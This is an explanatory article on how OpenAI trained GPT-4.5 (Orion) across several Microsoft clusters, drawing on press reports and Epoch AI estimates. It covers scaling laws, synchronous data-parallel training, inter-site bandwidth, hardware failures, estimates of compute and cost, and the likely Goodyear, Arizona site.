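# How OpenAI pretrained GPT-4.5 (Orion) across several Microsoft data centers

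## What GPT-4.5 was and how it came to be built

GPT-4.5, codenamed Orion during development, is a large language model that OpenAI released on 27 February 2025. It was the largest model the company had released up to then. Training it took more chips than any one cluster (a set of chips on one fast network) could supply, so OpenAI trained it across several Microsoft clusters at once.

OpenAI has published little about how it did this. Its release announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), has one sentence on the hardware, which credits "Microsoft Azure AI supercomputers" (Azure is Microsoft's cloud business) and gives no place, size or date. Some of the people who built the model said more in a video OpenAI released in April 2025. The remaining information comes from press reports, mostly based on anonymous sources, and outside estimates.

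### Pretraining, loss and scaling laws

A language model predicts how a text continues by assigning a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words or fragments of words, and in English they average about three quarters of a word. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside its neural network. OpenAI has never said how many parameters GPT-4.5 has. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, reported outside guesses of four or five trillion, compared with as many as 1.8 trillion for GPT-4.

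Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The training program feeds the model a huge body of text in batches. For each batch, it compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually came next, then adjusts every parameter slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. OpenAI calls this "unsupervised learning" because nobody has to label the text. A shorter stage, post-training, then turns this next-token predictor into a usable assistant, partly with feedback from people.

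Researchers track progress by test loss, the model's prediction error on text it has not trained on. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −log *p*, and the test loss is the average over many tokens. With base-2 logarithms, a probability of one half gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of one eighth gives a loss of three bits. The test text must be unseen because a model that has memorized it will seem more capable than it is, but this is hard to guarantee for a model trained on most of the internet. According to a remark in the April 2025 video, quoted in a page of technical notes titled *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's best test text was its own internal code.

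The cost of a run is usually counted in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb puts the total at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter per token, and working out the correction takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. (Some models use only part of their network for each token, and then N counts only the part in use.)

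The case for building a model as large as Orion rested on scaling laws, empirical patterns in which test loss falls smoothly as parameters, data and compute grow. The relationship is roughly a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same fraction of the loss. A developer can therefore train a series of small models, fit the curve and forecast how a much larger one will perform. According to the article *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, researchers first established this in a 2020 paper covering models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and 23 billion tokens, and in the 2022 "Chinchilla" paper, which went up to 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. The Chinchilla paper also found that a fourfold increase in compute is best used to double both the model size and the amount of data.

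If outside guesses about GPT-4.5's size are roughly right, it was more than two hundred times the size of the largest model in that second study. OpenAI had its own unpublished measurements at larger sizes, but it was still extrapolating. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2020 paper and now runs the rival company Anthropic, has said that "laws" is a misnomer and that these are "empirical regularities" he would bet on without being certain. The laws also cover only the loss. Developers find out afterwards how much better a model with a lower loss is at writing a program or giving advice.

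GPT-4.5 is a pretrained chat model of the older kind, which starts answering immediately. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1, first writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. It also starts as a pretrained model, but its developers then use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that rewards correct answers, until it learns to produce useful steps. A reasoning model does much of its extra computing when somebody asks a question, so it can get better at mathematics or code without being larger. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argued in an interview on release day that the two approaches help each other, since a model needs knowledge before it can reason (Kantrowitz 2025, *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*).

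### What "several data centers" can mean

A data center is a building full of computers, and it may house one cluster or several. A campus is a group of such buildings on one site, and a region is a wider area with one or more sites. "Multi-cluster training" could therefore describe training across two clusters in one building, two neighboring buildings on a campus, or campuses in different states. The engineering differs greatly between these cases because signals take longer to travel farther, and long-distance links usually carry far less data than the cabling inside a building.

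Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said in the April 2025 video that the compute was not available in one cluster and that the team had to go to "multicluster training". OpenAI has not confirmed anything more specific, and his description fits every arrangement just listed.

### Why the machines were Microsoft's

In 2024 OpenAI owned almost no AI hardware. Microsoft owned the data centers where OpenAI trained its models, ran its experiments and served its users, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development. Epoch AI treats OpenAI's cloud bills for that year as covering all its computing resources. OpenAI spent about $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on running finished models. Epoch AI estimates that it spent about $2 billion more on research compute, after adjusting for the way OpenAI spread that cost over several years.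 These figures are based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter.

Orion's main run accounted for only part of the training and research total of about $5 billion, which also paid for other models and a great many experiments. Epoch AI explains in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5...* that its "training compute" figures cover only a model's final run.

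Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor, with $13 billion in the company by early 2025 (Kahn, 2025, *The $19.6 billion pivot*). In return, it could use OpenAI's technology in its own products. In June 2024, OpenAI took on extra capacity in Oracle's cloud, but quickly clarified that this was for "inference and other needs" and that all pretraining of frontier models continued on supercomputers built with Microsoft (MSPoweruser, *OpenAI clarifies that Microsoft stays its primary cloud platform*). Orion was probably in the middle of its main run that month, so this is about as direct a statement as exists that the whole run took place on Microsoft's machines.

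Because OpenAI rented its clusters from Microsoft, it could not train a larger model than those clusters could handle, or start training before Microsoft had them ready.

### From plan to finished run, 2023 to 2024

The project began with an expected delivery of hardware. "We kind of knew that we had a big new cluster coming online," one of the builders recalled in the April 2025 video, dating the start to about two years earlier. The quote comes from Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes on the video, so the wording may not be exact. The date is plausible, because it falls in the spring of 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and is consistent with what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Congress that May. According to the log of company statements in Thompson (2024), he testified that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to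 do so within six months, so the company was planning a successor but had not started to train it.

OpenAI then spent about a year preparing. Part of that time went to what it calls de-risking runs, which are trials of a new design before the company commits its full cluster to it. The builders described several of theirs as very large. A change that helps a small model may stop helping as the model grows, so the team added changes in a careful sequence and checked whether each benefit held up with scale. Six to nine months before the launch, the researchers designing the model and the engineers responsible for the hardware began working together much more closely than on earlier projects, to fit the network's design to the machines it would run on. The builders said the whole effort took hundreds of people and nearly all of OpenAI's attention.

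Epoch AI thinks the main run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September, with a plausible length of 90 to 165 days. On 28 May 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced a new safety committee and said it had "recently begun training its next frontier model", which it did not name. That November, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had finished an initial round of training for Orion in September, in an article republished as NDTV's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*. Both reports fit Epoch AI's dates, but Epoch AI may well have drawn on them, so they don't independently confirm its estimate. A May start also fits the builders' recollection of a year's work before the run. Early on, the projected finishing date was as much as two years away, and it moved closer as the engineers fixed problems during the run.

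The Wall Street Journal reported on 20 December 2024 that OpenAI had carried out at least two large training runs for Orion, each lasting months and costing around half a billion dollars in computing, and that each had fallen short of researchers' hopes. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* quotes the article at length. The newspaper's sources also said that Microsoft had expected the model around the middle of 2024, which makes little sense if the only serious attempt began in May. An earlier large run with disappointing results would explain both the reported number of runs and Microsoft's expected date, and so would a de-risking run big enough for outsiders to count as a separate attempt. Asked on release day about reports of false starts, Chen said that OpenAI often stops, diagnoses and restarts its runs, and that it had done the same with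 GPT-4 and the reasoning models.

### The reports that Orion had fallen short

In November 2024, before anyone outside OpenAI could use Orion, the technology news site The Information reported that improvement in OpenAI's GPT models was slowing. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, The Information's sources said Orion improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Orion was reportedly better with language but not reliably better at programming, and it might cost more to run. A few days later, two sources gave Bloomberg a similar account. They said the model had done poorly in late summer on coding questions unlike those in its training data, and they did not consider it as big a step as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

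Bloomberg's comparison is more damaging. In OpenAI's naming convention, a whole version number stands for about a hundred times more compute, and half a number for about ten times more. GPT-3 to GPT-4 was a whole step, so one would expect a model with roughly ten times GPT-4's compute to gain less than that. GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was a half step, like Orion's, and Orion seemed to fall short of that too. However, these sources were judging an unfinished model, which OpenAI was still putting through months of post-training when they spoke.

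According to several accounts, a shortage of data was to blame. OpenAI had already used most of the good public text, and Bloomberg's sources traced the weak coding partly to a lack of code to train on. The company tried synthetic data (text generated by other models), some of it from GPT-4 and o1, but one employee worried that Orion would come to resemble those older models. It also hired programmers and mathematicians to write new material and explain their reasoning, but this could add little in bulk. The Wall Street Journal calculated that a thousand people writing 5,000 words a day would need months to produce a billion tokens. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens, which would take the same group about five thousand years to write.

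Two former OpenAI employees told Kahn, an editor at *Fortune*, that the company had originally meant Orion to be GPT-5 and gave it a lesser name when the expected leap did not come. *The Wall Street Journal* had also treated Orion and GPT-5 as one project. Chen said that OpenAI names a model by where it falls on the curve of compute and efficiency, and that this one fell where a 4.5 should. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI could have hoped for a GPT-5 and then applied its usual rule after measuring the result. The rule alone therefore does not show what OpenAI intended in 2023. When *Fortune* asked whether OpenAI had failed to produce a model worthy of the name GPT-5, a spokesperson said only that the company remained focused on improving both its GPT and its reasoning models.

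On 12 February 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would next ship GPT-4.5, "the model we called Orion internally", as its last model without a chain of thought. GPT-5 would follow as a system that combined the GPT line with the reasoning models. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February as a "research preview" to software developers and to subscribers paying $200 a month. Subscribers on cheaper plans had to wait at least another week because, Altman said, the company lacked the computing capacity to serve them.

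## How one training run was spread across several clusters

OpenAI first mentioned the arrangement in the livestream that launched GPT-4.5. According to Techzine's *OpenAI announces GPT-4.5, its latest model to power ChatGPT*, OpenAI trained the model in several data centers at once and made "aggressive" use of low-precision arithmetic. Chua's *Hidden messages from OpenAI GPT 4.5 announcement* places the remark about precision at 7:40 in the video.

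In the April 2025 video, Amin Tootoonchian said that OpenAI needed more than one cluster because it was aiming for another tenfold jump in compute. He added that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same software as GPT-4.

If Techzine paraphrased the launch remark correctly, the clusters in his phrase "multicluster training" were in at least two buildings, which could have been next door to each other or in different states.

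Low precision means storing each number in fewer bits. The numbers are less exact, but chips can process them and networks can send them faster. An H100, the Nvidia chip that many AI companies were using in 2024, can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. OpenAI has not said which formats it used, or whether it also shrank the data sent between sites.

### One step of synchronous training

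Large language models mostly train synchronously, meaning that all copies of the model move forward together. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros of the research firm SemiAnalysis explain the method in *Multi-Datacenter Training* (2024), and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* applies it to distant sites. Each site holds at least one full copy of the model. A step then goes like this:

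1. The training software divides the next batch of text among the sites.
2. Each site runs its share through its own copy and computes a gradient, which is a list of small corrections, one for every parameter.
3. The chips within each site combine their partial results over the fast internal network, so that the site ends up with a single gradient.
4. The sites exchange their gradients over the long links and average them.
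5. Every copy applies the same averaged correction, which leaves all the copies identical again.

Engineers call this data parallelism, because each site trains a full copy of the model on a different share of the data. Each site also splits its copy across many chips, since the model is far too big for one. Some chips may hold the early layers and others the later ones, or several chips may share a single large multiplication. Splitting the model this way works best inside a cluster, because the chips must exchange results many times during a step, while the gradient has to cross between sites only once per step.

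The sites need not be the same size. In an example from Patel and colleagues, one campus has 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic) and another has 75,000, so the second takes a share of the batch three quarters as large. For a batch of 60 million tokens, that would be about 34 million and 26 million. The average then has to be weighted:

g = (n₁ × g₁ + n₂ × g₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tokens at the two sites, and g₁ and g₂ are the average gradients over those tokens. A plain average would give each token at the smaller site a third more influence than a token at the larger one. With the right weights, the result is the same as if one site had processed the whole batch, apart from rounding. Splitting a synchronous run therefore costs time, but it doesn't change what the model learns.

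### How fast the link has to be

How much time it costs depends on the model, the batch and the link, and OpenAI has published none of these. The following example is hypothetical. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, of which it uses 400 billion for any one token, and that each step covers 60 million tokens. (The Chinese company DeepSeek used batches of up to 63 million tokens for its V3 model, according to Epoch AI.) By the 6 × N × D rule, one step takes

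6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (6 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Suppose also that the sites have 50,000 H100s between them. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, assumes a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100 and a utilization of 40%, the share of that peak a real run achieves. The 50,000 chips then perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, so a step takes about 7.2 seconds.

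The sites then exchange gradients. Each token uses only a fifth of the model, but 60 million tokens together use all of it, so the gradient has 2 trillion entries. At two bytes per entry, each of two sites must send the other 4 terabytes, or 32 terabits.

| Link speed, each way | Time to send the gradient | Full step if nothing overlaps | Extra time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 Tbit/s | 32 s | 39 s | 444% |
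| 10 Tbit/s | 3.2 s | 10.4 s | 44% |
| 100 Tbit/s | 0.32 s | 7.5 s | 4% |

These are worst cases, because a site can start sending the first parts of its gradient while it is still computing the rest. Even so, a 10 Tbit/s link would slow training seriously, while a 100 Tbit/s link would barely slow it. For comparison, a typical cluster network in 2024 gave each GPU up to 400 Gbit/s, which adds up to 20,000 Tbit/s for 50,000 GPUs.

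A 100 Tbit/s link is fairly ordinary over short distances. Patel and colleagues describe a standard arrangement that carries about 25 Tbit/s on one pair of optical fibers, so four pairs would be enough, and cloud companies often lay thousands of pairs between data centers less than about 50 kilometers apart. Long routes are harder because the signal needs an amplifier every 60 to 100 kilometers and both ends need more elaborate telecom equipment.

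Distance also adds delay. Light in fiber takes 43 milliseconds to travel from the US east coast to the west coast and back. In the example, this adds only 0.6% to a step, because the sites exchange gradients once every seven seconds. Patel and colleagues thought a delay of that size would be hard to overcome in standard synchronous training, but it would slow training severely only if chips on opposite coasts had to exchange results hundreds of times per step.

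Epoch AI's own calculation suggests that training across distant sites need not be much slower. For a hypothetical, far larger model of 72 trillion parameters, trained at 23 sites connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber, exchanging data between sites would lengthen the run by at most 5%. Each link would need 6,000 Tbit/s, but the whole network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Nvidia has tested a similar approach in practice by training a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

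Engineers with a slow link can use larger batches so that exchanges happen less often, but beyond a certain batch size, extra tokens improve the gradient very little. They can also send fewer bits per number. If they don't, low-precision arithmetic can make the problem worse. For instance, if 8-bit calculation halved the example's step to 3.6 seconds, the same exchange would take up twice as large a share of it.

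### Looser schemes, and the one OpenAI probably used

The sites could also average their copies of the model less often, with each site taking several steps on its own in between. In the example, averaging every ten steps would cut the overhead with a 10 Tbit/s link from 44% to about 4%. But the copies would diverge between exchanges, so the result would differ from training at one site, and the model may learn less from the same text. Patel and colleagues expected developers to apply this in tiers, with neighboring buildings exchanging often and distant regions rarely.

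In asynchronous training, each copy of the model sends its corrections to a central server when they are ready, collects the latest parameters and continues without waiting for the others. Google described such a system in 2012 and used it for its search and advertising models. But a correction may be out of date when it arrives, because other copies have changed the parameters in the meantime. Newer kinds of network trained poorly this way, so developers went back to synchronous training.

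OpenAI has not said which scheme it used for GPT-4.5. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, a report by the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists both the architecture and the training methods as undisclosed. The synchronous scheme seems most likely. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2024 that all frontier models up to then, including GPT-4, had used it. In the April 2025 video, according to Deciphr AI, one of the builders was asked whether anyone would ever run a synchronous pretraining job on 10 million GPUs, and expected something "semi-synchronous" instead. The answer seems to imply that the team was used to synchronous training, but it is weak evidence about this run.

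Google had trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, synchronously across several data centers by December 2023, before OpenAI began its run. Techzine was therefore wrong to call training in several data centers at once "a unique feat to our knowledge". Google's technical paper on Gemini describes groups of 4,096 of its own TPU chips, spread over several data centers, with data parallelism between the groups. Google had the advantage of sites that were close together. Around Council Bluffs, Iowa, it has three within about 15 miles of each other and a fourth some 50 miles away. When OpenAI began its run, there was no public precedent for splitting a frontier model's training between opposite ends of a country.

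### Why failures and slow chips cost more at this size

In a synchronous run, every chip has to finish a step before any can start the next, so if one chip is 10% slower, the whole run is 10% slower. At ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, utilization fell from 40% to 30% over thousands of steps as one chip after another slowed slightly, according to Patel and colleagues. Its engineers had to find and remove the slow chips, then restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's state.

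A chip that fails outright can stop the whole run, forcing the other chips to go back to the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since. A Linux Foundation (2026) webinar cites research by Meta that puts the average time between failures at 7.9 hours for a job on 1,024 GPUs and 1.8 hours for one on 16,384. If failures keep rising in proportion to the number of chips, a job on 50,000 would fail about every 35 minutes. If each failure takes ten minutes of restarting and repeated work, the run would lose roughly a quarter of its time.

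When a training run uses several clusters, the links between them can fail too, and after a failure every site has to resume from exactly the same step.

Some methods limit the damage from failures. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report that at Meta, synchronous training on around 100,000 GPUs was inefficient because failures were frequent and recovery was slow. Their method confines a failure to one copy of the model so that the other copies can keep training. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* describes another, in which a replacement machine reads the lost state from the memory of other GPUs instead of from slower storage. Google did something similar for Gemini. Whether OpenAI used either method is unknown, and companies have largely stopped publishing this kind of work, which they regard as a competitive advantage.

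### What went wrong during the run

Tootoonchian did mention one software change, a different "approach to state management" from the one OpenAI had used for GPT-4. The state of a run is everything needed to continue it, including the parameters, the running averages used to update them and the current position in the data. He did not explain the change, but training across several clusters would be an obvious reason for it, because the clusters have to save and restore a single consistent state.

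The builders recalled that hardware failure rates were significant early in the run, as they tend to be with a new generation of chips, and fell a good deal later. Patel and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which weak parts fail early and the rest run for a long time before wearing out. Companies try to weed out the weak parts by running new machines hard before putting them to use. OpenAI started the run before everything worked. The builders said they almost always start with many unresolved issues, because fixing them all first would delay a run unreasonably.

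One fault took a long time to find. The run kept crashing, but only once in every hundred or thousand steps, which Tootoonchian said was "very easy to dismiss". At seven seconds per step, as in the example above, that would mean a crash every twelve minutes to two hours. Possible causes included a broken chip, a chip that returned wrong answers without reporting an error, a mistake in the machine-learning code, and two operations running in the wrong order.

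The team voted on the most likely explanation, and the correct one got the fewest votes. The cause was a bug in a function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, an open-source library that much of AI research depends on. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* identifies the function as torch.sum. OpenAI mostly ran its own code, written in a language for GPU programs called Triton, and used PyTorch only for unusual cases where speed didn't matter. An engineer reading the code noticed that one of these cases used a code path that few other users would ever reach. Fixing the bug resolved several faults that had looked unrelated.

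The bug shows why the builders were reluctant to blame the hardware for every odd crash, even on a run where hardware was failing often. Nothing in their account suggests that the bug was related to using several clusters, and it could have occurred on a single one.

Other fixes made the run much faster. The builders remembered "a big performance boost" after they resolved a few issues, and some machine-learning changes also helped more than they had expected. If the early forecast of two years is taken literally, and the run took the 90 to 165 days that Epoch AI thinks plausible, progress must have sped up at least fourfold. Much of that speedup could have come from fewer interruptions rather than faster steps. The builders watched the loss curves throughout, and about half the trends that looked really bad turned out to be fine.

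Tootoonchian said that GPT-4.5 had been "at the edge of what we could keep up with" on the old software system. For the next tenfold increase, he wanted fault tolerance designed together with the training job, so that keeping the run alive would be less of a burden. He also wanted the network to handle its own faults without involving the training program. OpenAI has since worked on a network design meant to keep such faults from bringing down a job, which two of its engineers discuss in the OpenAI Podcast episode *Why AI needs a new kind of supercomputer network*. The company is making the design public.

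### The plan to link campuses

On 4 September 2024, when Orion's main run was probably in its last weeks, Patel and colleagues reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had a more ambitious plan to connect several very large campuses and carry out "giant distributed training runs across the country". Microsoft was building a campus in Wisconsin that would eventually be larger than all of Google's Ohio sites combined, and the partners were also working with firms such as Oracle, Crusoe and CoreWeave to get more capacity.

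The free part of the article covers future plans and doesn't describe the Orion run. The detailed chapter on OpenAI and Microsoft's plans is open only to paying subscribers. If the two companies were still planning to train across the country in September 2024, Orion's clusters were more likely to have been near one another.

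## Where the run took place and how much compute it used

### What "10x" referred to

The tenfold increase that took OpenAI beyond a single cluster was in compute. OpenAI and others have also cited tenfold gains in the model's intelligence and efficiency, but those figures don't measure the size of the run.

That target fits OpenAI's numbering. *GPT 4.5* quotes one of the builders as saying that each major GPT number is "a 100x increment". Two half steps must multiply to 100, so each is a factor of √100 = 10. Epoch AI finds the same 100x pattern in OpenAI's whole-numbered models before GPT-5. But if efficiency counts too, as Chen said on release day, a model could be called GPT-4.5 with less than ten times GPT-4's compute.

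The launch announcement gives no multiple for GPT-4.5's compute, saying only that new abilities arrive with "every new order of magnitude of compute". From this, *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* inferred that the model possibly used ten times as much as GPT-4o. Using GPT-4o rather than GPT-4 as the baseline nearly doubles the result of a tenfold increase, based on Epoch AI's rough estimates of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.

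According to Deciphr AI's notes on the video, the project aimed to build a model "10 times smarter" than GPT-4. The phrase was probably shorthand for the compute target, since no test measures intelligence on a scale that would give "10 times" a definite meaning.

OpenAI (2025) made the efficiency claim in the first version of the system card, the safety document it published with the model. There it described GPT-4.5 as its largest model, though not a frontier model, and as "improving on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than 10x". Kahn reported that OpenAI deleted the "not a frontier model" line within hours, for unclear reasons. The web version, OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, still describes the model as the company's largest.

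OpenAI has not explained what it meant by efficiency, so the sentence is poor evidence about the size of the run. If it meant that new methods could match GPT-4 with a tenth of the compute, then a run with ten times GPT-4's compute would have been equivalent to about a hundred times as much, and OpenAI would probably have called the result GPT-5. It can hardly have meant that the model was cheap to run, because OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o. The sentence may have been a garbled way of saying that the run used ten times GPT-4's compute.

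### Estimating the compute from the hardware

OpenAI has not published the figures that the 6 × N × D rule needs, but outside analysts can start from the machines instead:

C = chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds

GPT-4's training run is a guide to realistic utilization. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP on about 20,000 A100s, the Nvidia chip before the H100, over 90 to 100 days. Those chips had a combined peak of 6.28 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, which implies a utilization of about 42%.

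For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumes between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s and between 90 and 165 days. With a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip and a utilization of 40%, the low end is

40,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

and the high end is

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (165 × 86,400) ≈ 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

These are about 6 and 27 times GPT-4's total. A run with ten times GPT-4's compute falls within that range, and 50,000 H100s would complete it in 120 days.

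| Chips and duration | 16-bit total | Multiple of GPT-4 | 8-bit total | Multiple of GPT-4 | Rental cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40,000 for 90 days | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 6 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 10 | $130 million at $1.50 an hour |
| 50,000 for 120 days | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 10 | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 17 | $290 million at $2 an hour |
| 100,000 for 165 days | 5.7 × 10²⁶ | 27 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 48 | $1.2 billion at $3 an hour |

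The top and bottom rows are less likely than they look, because a run with both very few chips and a very short duration is less likely than a run with only one of these, and the same applies to the high values. Epoch AI gave the true value a 10% chance of being below each low estimate and a 10% chance of being above each high one. If the two quantities are independent and each follows a lognormal distribution, the range with the same 10% chance on each side narrows to about 1.5 × 10²⁶ to 4.6 × 10²⁶ for the 16-bit total, with a midpoint of 2.7 × 10²⁶, or 13 times GPT-4's total.

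The 40% utilization may be too high for a run that kept crashing in its early months. At 30%, training on the 50,000 chips would take 160 days instead of 120.

Low-precision arithmetic would raise the total. The H100's peak speed doubles in 8-bit arithmetic, but Patel and Nishball put the best utilization at 35%, compared with 40% for 16-bit, so the gain is a factor of 1.75 instead of two. Since OpenAI has not said how much of the work it did at low precision, the true figure could lie anywhere between the two columns. A FLOP count also treats 8-bit and 16-bit operations as equal, although 8-bit operations are less exact. An 8-bit run with 17 times GPT-4's operations may therefore have improved the model less than that multiple suggests.

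Another Epoch AI page, a 2026 summary of its findings, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If that is right, GPT-4.5 used less, which rules out the bottom row of the table in either format.

Epoch AI has also published a much lower estimate for GPT-4.5. In a list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, it put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵, only three times GPT-4's compute, and marked the number as low-precision. Its researchers took models whose compute they knew, fitted a curve relating compute to score on each benchmark, and used the curves to estimate GPT-4.5's compute from its scores. When they tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average and sometimes by as much as five.

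The hardware estimate deserves more weight. The lower figure would require 40,000 H100s to have finished the run in 46 days. The method behind it also underestimates the compute of any model that scores poorly for its size, as early reports suggested Orion did. In its analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI started from the cluster and the duration because it had better evidence for those than for the FLOP total.

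Even so, nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, because GPT-4's total is an estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, even database entries labeled "confident" are accurate only to within a factor of three.

### What the run cost

Each rental cost in the table is the number of chips times the hours times the price per chip-hour. For the middle row, that is 50,000 × 2,880 × $2, or $288 million. Epoch AI treats $2 as the usual market price and $1.50 to $3 as the plausible range. The price Microsoft charged OpenAI is not public. Low precision doesn't affect the rental cost, because OpenAI would pay for the same hours and get more arithmetic from them.

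Treating the price like the other two quantities gives a midpoint of about $390 million, not far from the $500 million per run that *The Wall Street Journal* reported. At $2 an hour, $500 million buys 250 million chip-hours, enough for about 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI has used $200 million as a round number for GPT-4.5's pretraining, but in a note to the same article it expected the cost to be only slightly below Grok 4's, which it put at around $500 million.

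The rent mostly pays for the hardware. Patel and Nishball estimated that the servers for a cluster of 100,000 H100s cost more than $4 billion, and that its electricity costs about $124 million a year. On those figures, the electricity for the middle row would cost about $20 million.

### The evidence for Goodyear, Arizona

Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has named the sites. The leading candidate is Microsoft's campus in Goodyear, on the edge of Phoenix. Epoch AI's estimate of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s is for that campus and is based on satellite images and a third party's estimate.

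Epoch AI's later timeline of the campus, *Microsoft Goodyear* (updated July 2026), fits that range badly. It shows only one building operating during 2024, with about 29,000 H100-equivalents, and lists OpenAI only as a "likely" user. *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025) gives a different date for the second building. It describes an Arizona cluster that Microsoft built for OpenAI one building at a time. It doesn't name the town, but the four buildings match the Goodyear campus.

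| Buildings | Epoch AI | Ontiveros and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | April 2023, 29,000 H100-equivalents | Finished in 2023, H100s |
| Second | January 2025, bringing the total to 58,000 | 2024, H200s |
| Third and fourth | September 2025, bringing the total to 205,000 | 2025, GB200s |

Ontiveros and colleagues count about 130,000 GPUs in all. This is compatible with Epoch AI's figure of 205,000 H100-equivalents, because each GB200 GPU has more computing power than an H100. The important disagreement is over whether the second building was running between May and September 2024, when Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained Orion.

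If Epoch AI's timeline is right, Goodyear could supply only 29,000 chips. Using 16-bit arithmetic, they would have delivered four to eight times GPT-4's training compute in 90 to 165 days and needed about 210 days to reach ten times. Training entirely in 8-bit could have reached ten times in about 120 days, but then OpenAI would have had less reason to use more than one cluster. The other chips must have been elsewhere, either at another site around Phoenix or much farther away. Microsoft's older OpenAI cluster in Iowa would not have been enough. Ontiveros and colleagues think it had about 25,000 A100s, equivalent to only about 8,000 H100s.

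If the second building was ready, the run could have taken place entirely on one campus. The two buildings together would have had about 58,000 chips (an H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory), enough to reach ten times GPT-4's training compute in 105 days of 16-bit training. Gradients would have traveled between the buildings over short, cheap fiber links. This would still match Techzine's report that OpenAI trained in several data centers at once.

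The timing is the weak point of this account. Ontiveros and colleagues give only the year 2024 for the second building, and the H200 was new that year, so a building full of them is unlikely to have been running by May. The building could have joined later, since a data-parallel run can restart from a checkpoint with more copies of the model. Epoch AI's date is also uncertain, because its analysts estimated it by interpolating between satellite images. But the building would have to have been ready about four months earlier than they estimated to help even at the end of the run, and about eight months earlier to be there from the start.

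A remark by Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Azure, also suggests that the sites were close together. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, published in late 2025, he said that companies would need to train across multiple regions but that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". Microsoft had supplied the machines for GPT-4.5, so he was in a position to know if OpenAI had already trained it across regions. He was promoting a new product, though, and may not have had Orion in mind.

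Neighboring buildings, or at least sites in one metropolitan area, therefore seem more likely than distant ones. Goodyear is the best guess for where at least part of the run took place, but the evidence is circumstantial. In May 2026 Microsoft indicated that it had trained one of its own models, MAI-Thinking-1, at the Goodyear campus. This shows that the site can host large training runs, but not that OpenAI used it for GPT-4.5.

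### Fairwater and the network between regions

Microsoft's next clusters for OpenAI, built to a design it calls Fairwater, were much larger. The first two sites are in Wisconsin and Atlanta. According to Ontiveros and colleagues, a standard Fairwater has one building for GPUs and a smaller one for storage and ordinary processors. The GPU building draws about 300 megawatts and holds more than 150,000 GB200 GPUs. Goodyear's first building, by comparison, has about 40 megawatts for its computers.

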